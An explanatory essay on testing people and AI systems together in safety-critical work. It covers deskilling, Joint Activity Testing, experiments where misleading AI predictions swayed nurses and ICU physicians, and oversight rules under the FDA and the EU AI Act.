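Losing a skill does not always reduce safety. Few engineers can still use a slide rule, and nobody is worse off for it. If doctors detect more adenomas with AI and it is nearly always available, their unaided performance may matter little. Suppose a hospital group carries out 10,000 colonoscopies a year, and the AI raises the detection rate by five percentage points but is out of order for 1 percent of procedures. Doctors using the AI would find adenomas in 495 more patients. If their unaided detection rate had fallen by six percentage points, they would miss adenomas in six more patients while the AI was down.

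This calculation assumes that the doctor's declining skill does not also lower the result *with* AI. If doctors stop noticing growths that the AI misses, much of the gain could disappear. The calculation also assumes that the AI's failures are brief and scattered. If a faulty update disabled it everywhere for a month, the doctors would miss about 50 patients instead of six. The US Naval Academy faced a similar choice when satellites made navigation by the stars seem unnecessary. It stopped teaching the skill in the late 1990s but brought it back in 2015, partly because an enemy might disrupt the satellite signals.

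It therefore seems reasonable to let people lose a skill if they could relearn it before they needed it, or if a second machine that fails for different reasons could replace it. The skills to protect are those people would need immediately and those they use to notice that the machine is wrong.

The simplest way to protect a skill is to practise it on real work. In the hospital example, doctors might perform one colonoscopy in 20 without AI. At the assumed five-point difference, they would miss adenomas in about 25 patients a year that the AI would have helped them find. They could avoid most of this harm by searching alone first and then switching the AI on for a second look, although the procedure would take longer. They could also practise on recorded videos.

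Rotation gives more people recent experience. A remote worker who spends some shifts retrieving stranded cars will know more about what a car can do on a blocked street, and a retrieval worker who sometimes answers requests can help in a surge. But each person gets less practice at any one job.

Simulators let people practise rare failures safely, but a crew that rehearses the same engine fire every year may learn little beyond that exercise. In 2018 Annemarie Landman and colleagues trained two groups of ten pilots in a simulator, one with predictable exercises and the other with varied, unpredictable ones. The second group did better in a later test that contained a surprise. The groups were small, and instructors can simulate only what they imagine. But varied practice may teach general habits, such as checking which instruments still agree before acting.

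All three remedies take staff away from productive work. A company that employs only enough people for an average day has no time to train them and no spare staff to call in when requests surge.

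## Testing people and machines together

People often discover lost skills, ignored alarms and overstretched helpers only after an accident. A hospital or airline can find some of these problems earlier by testing its staff and the machine together, including on cases where the machine does badly. Many researchers still test the machine alone. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, a 2026 paper on clinical evaluation, observes that studies comparing AI with physicians remain common, although a clinic needs to know whether physicians do better with the AI than without it.

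Testers can't answer that question by scoring the nurse and the software separately. In an invented example, 1,000 patients on a hospital's wards are getting worse. Most follow a typical pattern, but 40 follow an unusual one, such as a slow rise in heart rate while everything else looks normal.

| Pattern (invented figures) | Patients | Nurse alone catches | Software alone catches | Nurse with software catches |
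|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 960 | 816 | 912 | 931 |
| Unusual | 40 | 34 | 4 | 10 |
| All | 1,000 | 850 | 916 | 941 |

With the software, nurses catch 94 percent of the patients instead of 85 percent, but they miss 30 of the unusual patients instead of 6. If every missed patient came to the same harm, the hospital should still use the software, because 91 more patients would get help in time. But suppose that a missed patient dies in 1 percent of typical cases and 20 percent of unusual ones. Deaths would then rise from 2.6 to 6.3 per 1,000 patients, even though the average catch rate would be higher.

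Nobody could have worked out the last column from the two before it. A nurse who ignored the software would catch 34 of the 40 unusual patients, one who always followed it would catch 4, and one who always knew whether to trust the software or their own judgment could catch as many as 38. Where real nurses fall in this range depends on things like the display and their workload, so somebody has to measure it.

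Small changes in the setting can affect test results too. Singh (2025), in *A New Test Evaluation Regime Human AI Systems*, simulated several ways of combining people and AI in a search for improvised bombs. The combined systems' performance did not fall between the two cases that were supposed to bound it. Enlarging the map while keeping bomb density the same greatly changed how some arrangements compared with others.

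### How Joint Activity Testing works

Joint Activity Testing is a method for measuring how well people and a machine do together as their work gets harder. Dane Morey, Michael Rayo and colleagues at Ohio State University began developing it in 2020, and CSEL's *Joint Activity Testing* (2021), a notice from their laboratory, says they had used it in four domains by the following year. For software that warns of deteriorating patients, a test might go like this:

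1. Experts choose past cases with known outcomes and rank them by difficulty. A case can be hard because the signs are faint, because they conflict or because there is little time.
2. The testers run the software on every case and record how far its output was from the truth. They choose a set in which it does very well on some cases, moderately on others and badly on the rest.
3. Nurses judge the cases, some with the software and some without. The testers rotate the cases so that each one gets judged both ways, by different nurses.
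4. The testers score each judgement against what happened to the patient, and record how long it took.
5. They plot the software's performance along the bottom of a graph and the nurses' performance up the side, with a second line for nurses who worked without it.

If nurses assisted by the software do only slightly worse than unassisted nurses when it is badly wrong, they are recovering from its errors. If they do much worse, they are following it. Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* calls plots of this comparison Joint Performance Graphs and recommends looking at speed as well as accuracy, since a team may stay accurate on hard cases only by slowing down.

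Morey and Rayo say in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* that they designed the method to help anticipate situations nobody has tested. This is its most ambitious aim and probably the one it is least likely to achieve. If a team scores 90, 88, 86 and 84 at four increasing levels of difficulty, the trend suggests 82 at the next, but a brittle system could score 30. A decline in scores is a useful warning, but the absence of one offers little reassurance about harder cases.

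### Nurses with a misleading prediction

Morey, Rayo and David Woods published their largest test in June 2025 and summarised it in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). In the test, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases and rated their concern about the patient on a scale up to 10. A good rater would give high scores to patients heading for an emergency and low scores to the others.

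All participants could see the patient's vital signs, laboratory results and basic details. The researchers varied what the AI added:

- nothing;
- a percentage showing how likely the patient was to need emergency care;
- annotations marking the data that bore on the patient's condition;
- both the percentage and the annotations.

When the predictions were most correct, participants did 53 to 67 percent better than without AI. When the predictions were most misleading, they did 96 to 120 percent worse. Adding annotations to the prediction made no significant difference. Annotations alone pushed ratings in the same directions as the predictions did, but less strongly.

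The percentages compare the change in concern with the gap that participants showed between emergency and non-emergency patients when they had no AI. They don't count wrong answers, so a fall can exceed 100 percent. Suppose participants without AI rated emergencies 7 on average and other patients 4, a gap of 3 points. "60 percent better" would mean that ratings moved 1.8 points in the right direction. "110 percent worse" would mean that they moved 3.3 points in the wrong direction, so an emergency patient would get 3.7, less concern than a non-emergency patient gets without AI. A fall of around 100 percent therefore means that a misleading prediction led participants to rate an emergency about the same as they would normally rate a non-emergency. The figures don't measure how many patients would have died.

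These results also show how much an average can conceal. If a prediction improved judgement by 60 percent in 95 cases out of 100 and worsened it by 110 percent in the other five, the average effect would be

0.95 × 60 − 0.05 × 110 = +51.5 percent.

On this measure, the average would stay positive until misleading predictions made up 35 percent of the total, a share no hospital would knowingly accept.

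According to AI Frontiers, the algorithm struggled with some patients whom participants without AI assessed easily, and its misleading predictions led participants to misjudge those same patients. The people and the algorithm had appeared to have complementary strengths when measured separately. Morey and colleagues found that participants did not reliably recognise when a prediction was wrong, and suggest that the AI changed how they thought about the patient, rather than that it made them put in less effort. That is plausible, although ratings of concern are indirect evidence of what participants were thinking.

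The prediction might have done less harm if the screen had shown it less prominently. Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes it as a solid red bar and quotes Rayo as saying that it "roundly overwhelmed" any effect of the annotations. The experiment is strong evidence that annotations can fail to protect people from a bad prediction, but not that every kind of explanation will. Strong and colleagues describe a study in which clinicians who received explanations were better at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones.

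### Physicians who chose a dose first

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) found much more resistance to bad advice. The researchers put 38 intensive-care physicians, one at a time, in a simulated ward with a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and an experimenter playing the nurse. Each physician treated six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, by choosing hourly doses of fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure.

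The physicians examined the patient and chose their doses before they saw any advice. A screen then showed recommended doses with four kinds of explanation. The physicians could revise their doses and ask for a senior colleague's opinion. They also said whether they would stop a machine from giving the recommended doses automatically. The researchers had invented all six recommendations. Four were safe and two were unsafe, with extreme overdoses or underdoses.

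| | Unsafe advice (76 trials) | Safe advice (152 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Physician would stop it | 83% | 29% |
| Physician would stop it or wanted a senior opinion | 92% | not reported |

According to the study's abstract, 92 percent of clinicians rejected unsafe advice, but that figure includes those who only asked for help. Physicians had wanted a second opinion in 40 percent of trials before seeing any recommendation, so some of those requests probably reflected ordinary caution rather than suspicion of the AI. By the stricter figure of 83 percent, the physicians would not have stopped 13 unsafe recommendations themselves. They wanted a senior opinion on about seven of these, which would probably have led to a rejection, but neither stopped nor referred the other six.

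In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse then tried up to three times, following a script, to change the physician's mind. Two physicians, both junior, switched from stopping the unsafe advice to accepting it. Two are too few to estimate how often this would happen on a real ward, but they illustrate how a colleague can reinforce a machine's mistake.

Eye-tracking suggested that the explanations did little to help. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) analysed data from the 19 physicians for whom the tracking worked. These physicians looked at the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all the difference came from looks at the recommendation. They looked at each explanation 94 times in unsafe cases and 75 times in safe ones, a difference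 that could be due to chance in so small a group. The physicians rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but how highly they rated an explanation was unrelated to how much they had looked at it. A hospital that only asked its doctors whether the explanations helped would get a misleading answer.

### Why the two studies came out differently

Experience may be part of the explanation, since practising physicians should know more than nursing undergraduates. But senior physicians were only slightly more likely than junior ones to stop unsafe advice, and that difference could have been due to chance.

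The order of events seems at least as important. The physicians had already settled on a dose, so they could compare a strange recommendation with their own number. The nursing participants saw the prediction alongside the patient's data and had no earlier rating to compare it with. The errors also differed in kind, since an extreme dose is obviously wrong to anyone who knows the drug, while a 12 percent risk of an emergency looks much like any other percentage. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their extreme doses may have made physicians look better at catching errors than they would be in practice. They had also told the physicians that nobody had yet tested the system on new patients, and asking "would you stop this?" prompts people to look for a reason to stop it.

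The results are closer than the headline figures suggest. Festor and colleagues also measured how far advice moved each physician:

influence = (final dose − first dose) ÷ (recommended dose − first dose)

A physician who first chose 100 millilitres of fluid an hour, saw a recommendation of 500 and settled on 180 would score 0.2, having moved a fifth of the way towards the recommendation. On this measure, unsafe advice did not have significantly less influence than safe advice. A physician could refuse to let the machine give a dangerous dose and still be influenced by it. The physicians most influenced by unsafe advice tended to ask for a senior opinion, but this would help only if a senior colleague was available.

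Both experiments found that bad advice can shift trained people's judgement. They differ mainly in whether people stopped short of a dangerous decision. Researchers could test which explanation matters most by giving experienced nurses the same cases and predictions, and asking half of them for a rating before they see the prediction. For a hospital choosing a system now, asking staff for their own judgement before showing them the prediction is probably worth the time on the decisions that could do the most harm.

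### How far a test resembles the ward

The 12 licensed nurses in Morey and colleagues' study made at most 120 of its roughly 4,600 judgements. The analysis allowed for differences in clinical experience, but 12 people are too few to show how experienced nurses in general would respond. The students took part through a course activity, and their mistakes could not harm patients. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* found a similar collapse in face-matching when the AI was wrong, and warns that people with nothing at stake may be more willing to agree with a machine. Experiments may therefore exaggerate the harm.

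Testers also raise the error rate, which probably biases the results the other way. They have little choice, because if software misled people in one case out of 1,000, an experiment with 4,600 judgements would include only about five misleading predictions. In Festor and colleagues' study, a third of the recommendations were unsafe. A physician who sees an absurd dose recommended in the second or third case will examine the next one carefully, but one who has seen 500 sensible doses may not. The paid testers who approved coding commands for Anthropic became much less likely to refuse a dangerous one as the session went on.

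Frequent errors in a test can make checking look more rewarding than it would be in practice. Suppose that one recommendation in 100 were unsafe and physicians behaved as they did in the simulation. Of 10,000 recommendations, they would stop 83 unsafe ones and 2,871 safe ones, so about 97 percent of their objections would be to safe advice. They would not stop the other 17 unsafe recommendations themselves, though they would refer about half of them to a senior colleague. After being wrong that often, physicians would probably object less and so stop fewer of the unsafe recommendations.

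Six or ten cases are also too few for people to learn where a machine is weak or to grow complacent about it. The physicians had no time pressure and spent about five and a half minutes on each patient. On a real ward they would have been interrupted, but they could also have come back an hour later and noticed that the patient was worse. The simulation left out both the pressure and the chance to check again, so it is hard to say whether it made the physicians appear safer or less safe.

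One remedy is to place test cases in real work. Airport security agencies insert images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags and then tell the screener it was a test. This measures whether screeners notice rare threats during an ordinary shift. A hospital could insert false predictions in the same way, provided the software withdrew each one before anyone could act on it. The hospital would need the staff's agreement beforehand and would have to keep the tests rare, or nurses would start to assume that every odd prediction was a test.

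*MDEF-AI*, a 2026 framework for evaluating clinical software after a hospital has installed it, would suit the long period between such tests. Evaluators first record local conditions, such as how urgent the work is and how experienced the staff are. They then measure the software's accuracy on the hospital's own patients and how clinicians respond to it. This can reveal slow changes that a one-day experiment would miss, but it depends on real errors occurring, and the worst may not occur for years. By deliberately testing bad predictions, evaluators can study such errors before any patient is at risk.

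When a test reveals a weakness, Morey and colleagues advise against relying on retraining the software on the failed cases, because every test misses some weaknesses and retraining can create new ones. They would put more effort into helping people recognise and recover from errors. After any change, the team should repeat the test with new cases, since good results on the old ones may show only that the software has learned them.

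### Where researchers have looked

About a third of the research on human-AI teams concerns high-stakes work such as aviation, emergency response and health care. Kargarnovin and colleagues sorted their 104 studies by setting:

| Setting | Share of studies |
|---|---|
| General workplace or team tasks | 22% |
| Games and entertainment | 19% |
| Aviation, military and defence | 12% |
| Emergency response and public safety | 11% |
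| Health care | 9% |
| Transport and driving | 3% |

Games account for about twice as many studies as health care. Even a study classed as aviation or health care may have used a simple simulation with students. Kargarnovin and colleagues call for studies that follow teams over time in real settings, which would show whether people learn a system's limits, lose skills or stop checking. Their review covers only peer-reviewed work in English, so it leaves out tests that companies and armed forces don't publish.

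Newer agents have had little testing in practice. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a review from November 2026, found 13 reports on systems that met its definition of an agent. Only two evaluated nurses and AI working together in live care, and none examined who was held accountable after an error. The trials at Penda Health in Kenya show that researchers can study joint work with real patients, but also that such trials must be very large to provide evidence about rare disasters.

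*Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a 2025 review, found only five studies that measured clinicians' performance, their decisions about the AI's advice and their attitudes towards it. If a study reports only that accuracy fell, a designer can't tell whether clinicians trusted bad advice or rejected good advice, and the two problems need opposite remedies.

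Joint tests are slow and expensive, as Morey and colleagues concede. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) proposes three tiers of testing to keep the cost down. Developers would run automated benchmarks on every version of a system, use cheaper substitutes for team tests while they adjust the design, and bring in real participants as the system nears deployment. The paper would rightly keep standalone tests, since a driverless car has to brake for a pedestrian whether or not anyone is supervising it. The cheaper substitutes need care, because a simulated nurse, for example, can show only the mistakes its designers gave it.

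Joint Activity Testing also needs evidence of this kind. AI Frontiers reports that every test has exposed significant weaknesses in technology that looked impressive alone, and that organisations used the results to decide whether to adopt it. This shows that the method finds problems, but it is still unknown whether organisations that use it go on to have fewer accidents. So far, the method's own developers are best placed to find out.

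### What the rules require

Regulators already require some joint testing, most concretely in aviation. US and European certification rules require flight-deck equipment to behave predictably, let pilots intervene, and help them manage errors that can reasonably be expected in service. Manufacturers can use analysis, simulator sessions and flight tests to help show compliance. The rules set no minimum share of crews that must recover when the automation is most misleading, so much depends on which failures the manufacturer chooses to test. In its simulator, for instance, Boeing tested only a mild version of the MCAS failure, which would fall at the easy end of the graph used in Joint Activity Testing.

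In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally expects makers of software that marks suspicious areas on scans to compare how well doctors read the scans with and without it. This tests doctors and software together, but the main result is usually an average over readers and cases, which can hide what happens when the software is badly wrong. For medical devices more broadly, the agency's 2016 guidance on human factors recommends watching at least 15 people from each group of users carry out the critical tasks. A test with 15 people has a 79 percent chance of revealing a problem that affects one user in ten, but only a 14 percent chance of revealing one that affects one in 100. In 2021 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published non-binding principles for machine learning in medical devices, under which developers should focus on the performance of the human-AI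 team, but the principles set no pass mark.

The EU AI Act's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a July 2026 amendment postponed this and the other duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 in areas such as critical infrastructure, and until 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. Most systems already on the market by those dates will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. Aircraft come mainly under separate aviation law.

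Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, override it and stop it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines an unusual provision in the article, which requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on AI. A provider could try to comply by putting a warning in the manual, but being aware of the tendency doesn't ensure that overseers can resist it. For example, a nurse may know that a system's predictions are sometimes wrong and still be unable to tell when a particular one is.

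*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) finds no clear standard for effective oversight and predicts that testing for it will be complex. The EU AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against measures and thresholds set in advance, but a provider could meet a threshold for the software's accuracy without showing that anyone can catch its errors. A regulator could close much of this gap by also requiring providers to measure how often typical users of the system avoid a dangerous decision in the cases where its output is most misleading. The provider would have to report that figure separately from the average, alongside the result for similar users working without the system, and measure it again after any update that changes which errors the system makes.
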